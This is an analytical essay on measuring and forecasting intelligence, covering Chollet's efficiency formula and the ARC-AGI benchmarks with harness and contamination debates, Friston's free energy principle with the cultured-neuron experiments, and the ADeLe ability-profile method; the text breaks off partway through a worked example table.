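If someone plays chess like a champion, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. We can't make the same inference about a chess program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system any amount of skill at a task, without making it better at anything else, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data.

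Even a lookup table can be highly skilled. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master that game and still be useless at every other. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

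Chollet, then a researcher at Google, concluded that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill instead of how much skill it has. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He compared the human mind to the human body, which can run, swim and climb Everest but would be no use on Venus. People asked to find the longest route through a set of points, instead of the shortest, do worse than a very simple rule. In his view, a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and for AI it makes sense to choose the tasks that matter to people.

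### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. The terms then mean:

- *Value* is how much the tester cares about the task.
- *Skill* is the score that counts as doing the task well enough.
- *Priors* are the share of those 1,000 bits that the system already contains before training.
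- *Experience* is the useful new information that each step of training offers, added up and divided by 1,000. If a slow learner misses something and has to see it again, it counts again.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the 1,000 bits that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might go through. Any course that doesn't bring the system to the required skill adds nothing.

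Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice cases fails on the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test case, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet chose the test case to make this point, and the short rule would have been correct if the label were "false". But the example shows why he thinks that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than finding the shortest program that fits past data.

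### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose two systems learn the 1,000-bit task to the same standard, and we set value and skill at 1 for both. Programmers built most of the solution into System A. System B started with very little of it and missed some of the information the first time it appeared.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the solution it starts with | 800 bits | 100 bits |
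| Useful information in its training | 200 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Still missing after the generalization calculation | 100 bits | 500 bits |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.10 | 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.42 |

System B scores four times as high, although it needed more than five times as much useful information from training. Built-in knowledge counts against A twice, because it raises the priors and also lowers the generalization difficulty. If we ignored the second effect and gave both systems a difficulty of 0.5, A would score 0.50 and B 0.42. B's advantage also depends on learning reasonably fast. If B needed so much repetition that its experience came to 5,400 bits, its score would fall to 0.09, just below A's.

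An ordinary performance test would give A and B the same mark. Chollet's formula takes account of where each system started, what it learned from and where it ended up, so it reflects development more than a performance score does. But it still reduces the learning to one number and leaves out the order in which abilities appeared. It also gives a score near zero to a system that could already do the task before training, so the most reliable performer may be rated the least intelligent. The formula suggests that B will need less training than A on the next unfamiliar task, provided that task resembles those in the average.

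*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but still counts it as one sign of intelligence. That seems right, since we also call people intelligent for what they already understand.

### What nobody can compute

A tester can choose the value and measure the skill. The other three terms depend on the length of a shortest program, which nobody can compute in general. As with Kolmogorov complexity, that length also depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet wrote that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

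For a large language model, even where to start measuring is unclear. If we start before training, the training text counts as experience. If we start when a user first gives the model a puzzle, whatever it learned from that text counts as priors, and solving the puzzle requires less generalization. To measure either experience or priors, we would need to know how much of the puzzle's solution was already in the training text or the model's parameters.

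### A puzzle in place of a formula

Chollet published a practical test alongside the formula. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid. The player has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid exactly, including its size.

In one puzzle, each "before" grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the "after" grid, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Nobody tells the player that the shapes are objects or that one of them moves. The player sees only coloured squares, which a computer program receives as numbers.

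Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. This substitutes for measuring generalization difficulty directly. Everyone gets the same few examples of each puzzle, which limits experience within it. Chollet controlled priors by using only ideas that psychologists think infants have or soon develop, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and movement towards a goal.

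But the ARC score is just the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't account for what a system learned beforehand, so a person and a model that has trained on a million similar puzzles would get the same credit for the same answers. Chollet acknowledged that ARC didn't quantify generalization difficulty and might be open to shortcuts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run competitions on the test, has partly made up for this by reporting cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the relationship between cost per task and performance as a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But cost per task leaves out the cost of training, which is where a developer would spend money to raise a system's skill.

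Cost also depends on factors unrelated to intelligence. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cost $38.99 a puzzle in the official run and $19.69 in its developers' own run on public puzzles. The developers think failed requests to the model's servers caused most of the difference. For humans, the cost depends even more on what we count. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost 0.067 cents.

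### The first two versions

AI systems took much longer to do well on ARC-AGI-1 than on most AI tests. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before the network answers. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%.

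ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports tests with 407 people, who earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct puzzle.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
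| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Modality-driven search | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% | not given here |

The competition winner was a small network running under strict hardware limits, which partly explains the difference between the first row and the others. No competitor reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025.

### ARC-AGI-3

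The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, random play almost never completes a level beyond the first.

This comes closer to Chollet's formula because the score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring:

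level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If a typical successful human takes 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A player can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer actions than the human, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completed the first three in as many actions as the human and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model won 60% of the games.

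The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. So some untrained people can finish each game, but an average person might not finish them all. The human figure for each level is also based only on players who completed that level.

| Model | Score without special support | Reported |
|---|---|---|
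| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | at release, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026 |

The first row comes from an April revision. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. On 14 April the foundation changed the human standard from the second-best player to the median and republished 15 of the games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparisons across that date mix changes in the models with changes in the test. The changes in the test could explain small differences, but not a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

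### Two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same model under two harnesses. A *harness* is the software that shows the model each frame of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the early parts.

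| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The test set has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. As of early October, ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published a later official score that beats either result.

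ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness for official scores. It had seen Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rise from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained human knowledge about particular kinds of games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gave the new score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, while OpenAI claimed a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games. Chollet replied that settings are fair if they weren't made for ARC and any customer can use them, as long as testers clearly report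 the settings and the cost.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since those scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same kind of help, so the model mattered as well. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions under which people played.

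### What Chollet and ARC Prize expected

In 2019, Chollet thought an ARC solver might work by writing programs. Researchers would create a small programming language with ideas such as objects and symmetry built in, and the solver would search for a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. He believed building this language was critical to progress on general AI.

The 2020 winner did something similar and reached 20%. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, still gets results with this approach, using a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. But the systems with the highest scores are language models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they didn't need a hand-built language of objects and symmetries.

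Chollet's defenders could say that these models have learned to write programs for themselves. Astra kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, and when testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote maze solvers and patrol models for individual games. This is close to what Chollet predicted, except that he expected researchers to hard-code the basic ideas.

Chollet was right that the deep learning systems of 2019 couldn't solve ARC. The foundation also says that as of March 2026, language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

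Chollet also predicted that a human-level solver could learn almost any task a human can relate to after people showed it a few examples. He supported this by noting that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success elsewhere. He called the claim "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that progress on chess would bring progress on a wide range of mental abilities. The comparison was apt because both arguments rely on the assumption that abilities that occur together in people will also occur together in machines.

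Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. The foundation now says that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. After scores rose rapidly, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. This was consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But nobody had stated what else a model with a perfect score should be able to do, so there were few predictions to check.

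The writer Alberto made a bolder forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July, without using any theory of intelligence. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for its successor, and he wrote that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. With the adapter, they did so in September, but the score on the Standard harness is 62.7%, still short of saturation.

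### Real progress or a target?

The foundation says the scores tracked a change in how AI works. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models much larger and scores on many other tests rose, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved until OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC was the only test at the time to identify this change precisely, and links the later rise on ARC-AGI-2 to the success of AI coding tools. The timing supports the first claim fairly well. The link to coding tools is weaker, because the foundation drew it afterwards and many other test scores were rising in the same period.

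Developers also had good reasons to train models for the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in their model documents in 2025. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used ARC's usual numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

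The same question came up with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, yet did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, said this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test couldn't show what Anthropic had trained the model on.

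Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard. The foundation concluded from its harness experiments that trouble seeing the grid wasn't holding leading models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. If the paper is right, some of the rise in scores may come from models getting better at reading grids of numbers.

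Both accounts are probably partly true. Reasoning models can solve secret puzzles that earlier models couldn't, and practice on similar puzzles probably made the improvement look broader than it was. In Chollet's terms, developers may have raised both the efficiency and the priors, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. To learn more, *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the same rule in closely related problems.

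### Forecasting other tasks from ARC scores

Chollet wrote that researchers should establish how well a test of intelligence predicts success on a range of real tasks, and admitted that this hadn't been done for ARC. He planned to study it in large groups of people, and later in AI systems. No such study seems to have settled the question, and the available comparisons aren't encouraging.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score didn't mean that the model was weak elsewhere, as OpenAI says it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. These results fit the warning in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

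Astra's score does support a forecast about similar games. Its developers could reasonably expect it to do well on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which also requires working out a hidden rule from feedback, as long as the harness let it remember earlier cards. The score is much weaker evidence of how well Astra would run a business or care for a patient, where the goals are open-ended and the same action can have different results. ARC Prize says that the games, with their fixed rules and definite endings, don't represent the complexity of the real world.

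## The free energy principle and the neuron-culture experiment

According to the British neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, a brain behaves as if it were trying to keep its surprise low. The principle is much broader than Chollet's measure and is meant to cover what a mind is, how it learns and how it acts. In the interview *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, Friston extends this description to any entity with persistent characteristics.

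*Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry*, a 2024 review, applies the principle on several time scales. Perception and action lower free energy from moment to moment, learning lowers it by changing the brain's connections, brain growth lowers it over childhood, and evolution lowers it over generations. A principle that accounted for all this would be an ontology, a developmental model and a predictive model in one.

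### Surprise, belief and free energy

Suppose a woman wakes at night and hears tapping at the window. Before she heard it, she thought rain and dry weather were equally likely. She believes that rain makes this sound on 90% of rainy nights, and that a branch makes it on 20% of dry nights. These beliefs are her *generative model*, an account of how hidden causes (the weather) produce observations (the tapping).

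Her model gives the tapping a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. *Surprise* is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.60. Engineers calculate a language model's loss on one token the same way. By Bayes' rule, she should now assign rain a probability of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and dry weather 0.18. This corrected belief is called the *posterior*.

*Variational free energy*, F, scores any belief q she might hold, right or wrong:

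F = KL(q, posterior) − ln p(observation)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior, and it is zero only when the two match. If she leaves her belief at 0.5 each,

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.82) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.18) = 0.26

F = 0.26 + 0.60 = 0.86

| Belief in rain | KL | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 82% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.68 |

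Updating her belief to 82% lowers F to 0.60, which is the surprise. Raising her belief above 82% increases F again, because she would be too confident. No belief can take F below 0.60, because she has already heard the tapping and the surprise is fixed.

This indirect way of using Bayes' rule helps when there are too many possible causes to add up. F also equals the average, under q, of ln q − ln p(cause and observation). For the 50% belief, this is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.10), or 0.86 again. A system can therefore lower F step by step without calculating the posterior or the surprise.

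If she hears tapping on many dry nights, she should also raise the 20% in her model, which counts as learning. Her actions affect what she observes next. *Active inference*, the part of the theory that covers action, holds that an agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. Drawing back the curtain lowers it by showing her whether it is raining. If her model also includes an expectation that the bedroom floor stays dry, closing the window lowers it by making that outcome more likely. According to *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, minimising expected free energy lets an agent optimise its decisions and resolve uncertainty.

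One old objection to the free energy principle is that a creature that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, silent room for ever. The usual reply is that people expect food, light and company, so they would soon find the room surprising. This reply works only because the defender has put those expectations into the model. So, as with Chen's definition of intelligence as prediction, a forecaster can't use the principle without first knowing the system's generative model.

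### Could anything count against the principle?

When the dealer in the card-sorting game changes the rule, one child might keep sorting by colour, another might switch at once, and a third might build a house with the cards. A theorist can describe all three as minimising free energy by saying that the first child's model gives rule changes a low probability, the second's gives them a high probability, and the third's includes a strong expectation of building houses.

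Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, pointed out that different applications of the principle assume different generative models, approximations and ways for neurons to carry them out. If the data don't fit, researchers can't tell whether one of these assumptions is wrong or the brain isn't Bayesian.

In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) argued that the principle is "an empty formalism" and that asking it for falsifiable predictions is a category error. Andrews compared it to a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka published in 1910 to describe chemical reactions. In 1926, Vito Volterra used the same equations for fish in the Adriatic, where predators had multiplied when the First World War almost stopped fishing. A count of fish could refute the claim that the equations describe the Adriatic, but not the equations themselves. Andrews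 proposed keeping the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics and calling anything with an interpretation added an "FEP model". This distinction would explain how writers have used one principle to support both the view that mind and matter are separate and the view that they aren't.

Friston largely agrees. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which he wrote with several colleagues, compares the principle to that of least action in physics. A physicist can use least action to simulate a particular throw of a ball, but it isn't a set of instructions for throwing one. On this view, scientists *apply* the free energy principle and *test* the models they build with it. Choosing a specific generative model commits them to a specific theory, which can be false. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats the argument almost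 word for word.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that nobody can test the principle but rejects the comparison with least action, because physicists could have found that most physical systems don't obey least action. It argues that a closer match is Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws and is true as a matter of mathematics.

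Critics and proponents of the free energy principle disagree less about falsifiability than the tone of the debate suggests. Byrnes, in the blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents say so too. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defends it against a different charge, that its users mistake their model for the thing modelled.

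Another complaint seems more serious to me than whether the mathematics can be false, and it applies to the models as well.

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers think active inference makes predictions so similar to those of other theories that a successful prediction does not count in its favour.

### Two hidden sources and a dish of neurons

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested one specific model on living cells. The team, which included Friston, grew about half a million cells from the cortex of rat embryos in each dish, on a grid of 64 electrodes. Within about ten days the neurons had formed a network that responded to electrical pulses.

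A computer switched two hidden sources on and off at random, independently of each other. Once a second, 32 of the electrodes either gave a pulse or stayed silent. Half of them copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse, so the neurons received only a mixture of the two sources. A session had 256 of these one-second rounds, followed by a rest of about four minutes. Each experiment ran for 100 sessions, or about 14 hours.

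The researchers counted the spikes at each electrode between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse. Over the sessions, some groups of neurons began to respond mostly when source 1 was on, and others when source 2 was on. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons reduced this effect, so the neurons were probably learning.

Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, reported the learning and called it consistent with the principle. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, compared recorded responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Both earlier papers interpreted learning that had already happened. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the principle can arguably describe any data. Finding a description that fits is therefore not enough,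 so the paper also makes a forecast.

### Forecasting sessions 11 to 100

The model reduces each culture to two artificial neurons, one for the group that responds more to source 1 and one for the group that responds more to source 2. Each neuron weights the 32 inputs by the strength of its connections, adds them up, and responds more strongly the further the total exceeds a threshold. In the Bayesian reading, the response is the culture's belief about whether a source is on, the connections are its beliefs about how the sources are mixed, and the threshold is its prior belief about how often a source is on.

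A connection grows when its electrode pulses while the group is active, and a second term holds it back as it gets stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, it settles at

connection = average(response × pulse) / average(response)

Suppose a group's responses in four rounds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and an electrode pulses only in the first two. The connection settles at (0.9 + 0.7)/2.0 = 0.8, the share of the group's total activity that occurred when that electrode was pulsing.

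The researchers estimated the thresholds and starting connections from the first ten sessions. They then calculated the response to each later set of pulses and used the calculated responses to update the connections. They repeated this up to session 100 without using the later recordings to correct the model. In 30 experiments, the predicted connections differed from the estimated ones by less than 4%, even in the last session. Isomura and colleagues also report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in that session.

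The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connections, so a typical error could be as large as 20% of a typical connection (the square root of 0.04). An error of 4% is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Each electrode pulses half the time, so a group that had learned nothing would have connections near 0.5. An ideal learner would end with 0.875 for the 16 electrodes that mainly carry its source and 0.625 for the rest. If a culture got only a third of the way there, predicting no learning, with every connection at 0.5, would give an error of about 3%.

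The researchers also found a strong correlation between predicted and estimated connections, which a flat guess of 0.5 couldn't produce. But a forecast that every connection would stay as it was in session 10 might, and the main text of the paper doesn't compare the model with that forecast.

### A real forecast, but a narrow one

This is a developmental forecast in the strict sense. A fixed rule turns data from about the first 83 minutes of training into numerical predictions, which data from the next twelve and a half hours could have shown to be wrong. Neither Piaget's stages nor the stages found in a language model's training produced a forecast like this.

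The forecast doesn't fully separate past from future, because the researchers sorted electrodes into groups by their average responses over all 100 sessions. Someone forecasting live after session 10 wouldn't yet have known which electrodes to average. Every session also repeated the same sequence of pulses, so the forecast concerns later responses to a familiar input.

The researchers didn't measure the connections directly either. They calculated the "observed" connections by putting the recorded responses into the model's own formula, so they aren't the independently measured cause that Brainerd asked for. Forecasting the connections successfully is therefore largely the same as forecasting the responses.

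The neurons couldn't influence the pulses, so the experiment didn't test the theory of action. Isomura said in a press release from RIKEN (2023), the Japanese research institute where he works, that the results suggest that the principle "is the self-organizing principle of biological neural networks". Two averages per dish on one task are limited evidence for such a general claim.

### Drugs as changes of belief

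If a neuron's threshold encodes a prior belief, a drug that makes neurons more or less excitable should change that belief. Isomura and colleagues simulated one network with a prior of 80% that each source was on and another with a prior of 20%, when the true figure was 50%. Both learned to separate the sources much less well than a network with an accurate prior.

The researchers then gave bicuculline, which blocks inhibitory signals, to six cultures and diazepam, which strengthens those signals, to seven. The average response rose from 3.0 spikes to 3.7 with bicuculline and fell to 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs impaired the learning, as expected from the simulations.

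The drug result supports the model less than the forecast does. The 80% and 20% were stand-ins for the drugs' effects, so the simulations predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Many other theories would also predict that a network learns worse when its normal balance of excitation and inhibition is disturbed.

### Would another learning rule have predicted the same?

The first half of the model's learning rule, that neurons active together strengthen their connections, goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. Isomura and colleagues argue from earlier modelling that a simple Hebbian rule can't separate the sources. If they're right, that rule would have predicted the wrong outcome, and the experiment counts against it. But in the main text they don't run that rule, or any other rival, on the same cultures to compare its errors with the model's.

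A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could propose the same Hebbian rule with the same restraining term. This rival theory would make the same numerical predictions because, as the researchers proved, the quantity this network minimises is equivalent to variational free energy once there are enough data. The experiment supports the rule, and the free energy principle adds an interpretation of the rule and a reason to look for it.

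A failed prediction wouldn't have refuted the principle either. Isomura and colleagues also describe the simple Hebbian rule as Bayesian learning, under a poor generative model with biased priors. If the cultures had followed that rule, a defender could have said that they were minimising free energy under the poor model. As Friston described, an experiment can refute a particular model but not the principle.

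### Work since 2023

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the 2023 experiment the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) used much the same design in 27 experiments on 12 new cultures, with up to 992 recording electrodes. These neurons also came to distinguish the sources, and free energy fell.

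They write free energy as *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity is how far a belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. When the woman at the window changes her belief from 50% to 82%, complexity rises from 0 to 0.22 and accuracy rises from −0.86 to −0.38, so free energy falls by 0.26. Both also rose in the cultures, and accuracy rose more. This is a useful replication of the learning by different researchers, but they calculated free energy with the same kind of model and don't seem to have repeated the forecast from early sessions.

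*Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* (2026) uses the framework to examine whether animals adapt to a new environment within a few trials by shifting attention or by relearning connections. The principle allows both, so researchers can choose between them only by using the details of each model.

*Predicting individual learning trajectories in zebrafish via the free-energy principle*, a 2025 preprint, applies the method used on cultured neurons to live animals. It fits a model to each fish's brain activity as the fish learns when to move and when to stay still in a virtual-reality task. The preprint reports that these models predict later brain activity, connections and how accurately a fish performs after training. This is much closer to predicting what an intelligent system will do. It is also easier to check against a rival, since anyone could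 extrapolate each fish's early learning curve without using a theory and see which forecast is more accurate.

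## Ability profiles that predict success on a new task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out to predict whether a particular language model would answer a particular question correctly, rather than starting from a general account of minds as the free energy principle does. To do this, they measured the model's abilities and the question's demands on the same scales.

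An average score can't predict whether a system will succeed on a particular new task. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that average implies the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

### Rating what a question demands

The method, called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), begins with 18 rubrics for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more, each on one kind of demand. Eleven cover thinking skills such as attention, logic, learning a concept from examples and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. Two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A nineteenth measure is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

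In the Sally-Anne puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Someone can rate a question this way before anyone has tried to answer it. This is a big advantage over the Rasch model, where the tester has to learn a question's difficulty from other test-takers' results.

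The levels are supposed to have a fixed meaning. In the supplement to their 2026 *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues define a level-4 question as one where a group of 10,000 people would have a 95% chance of including somebody who gets it right, which means only about 3 people in 10,000 could answer it. But most five-year-olds can solve the Sally-Anne puzzle, so it is hard to see how it could be at level 4. It seems safer to treat the levels as careful ratings than as measured quantities.

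### Can a language model do the rating?

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. Paying people to produce the ratings would have cost too much, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people independently rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good. They then agreed on a single rating for each question, and GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86. This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do, but not that the ratings are right. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no true level to compare them with.

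GPT-4o was also one of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This was still true when another model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rating, and the forecasts were about as good overall. This suggests that GPT-4o was not the most predictable simply because it had given high ratings to whatever it found hard.

### From results to a profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic in it, and the failure would lower its measured ability in chemistry.

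Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used to measure that ability. If someone made the test harder by including each level-5 question 500 times, the score would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the model's success rate at each level would be the same. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

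Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families: OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama 3, and small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they were also better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that ability.

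The ratings also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities. According to *ADeLe*, an account of the study by Microsoft, whose researchers helped run it, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. This helps explain why researchers who used different tests disagreed about whether language models can reason.

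### One question worked through

In this invented example, a model plays a written version of the card-sorting game. It reads descriptions of a dozen cards, including which ones the player sorted correctly, and has to decide where the next card should go. The table compares the game's three main demands with the model's abilities. The Rasch formula gives the chance of success from the gap between ability and demand.

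| | Demand | Ability | Gap | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2 | 4 | +2 | 88% |
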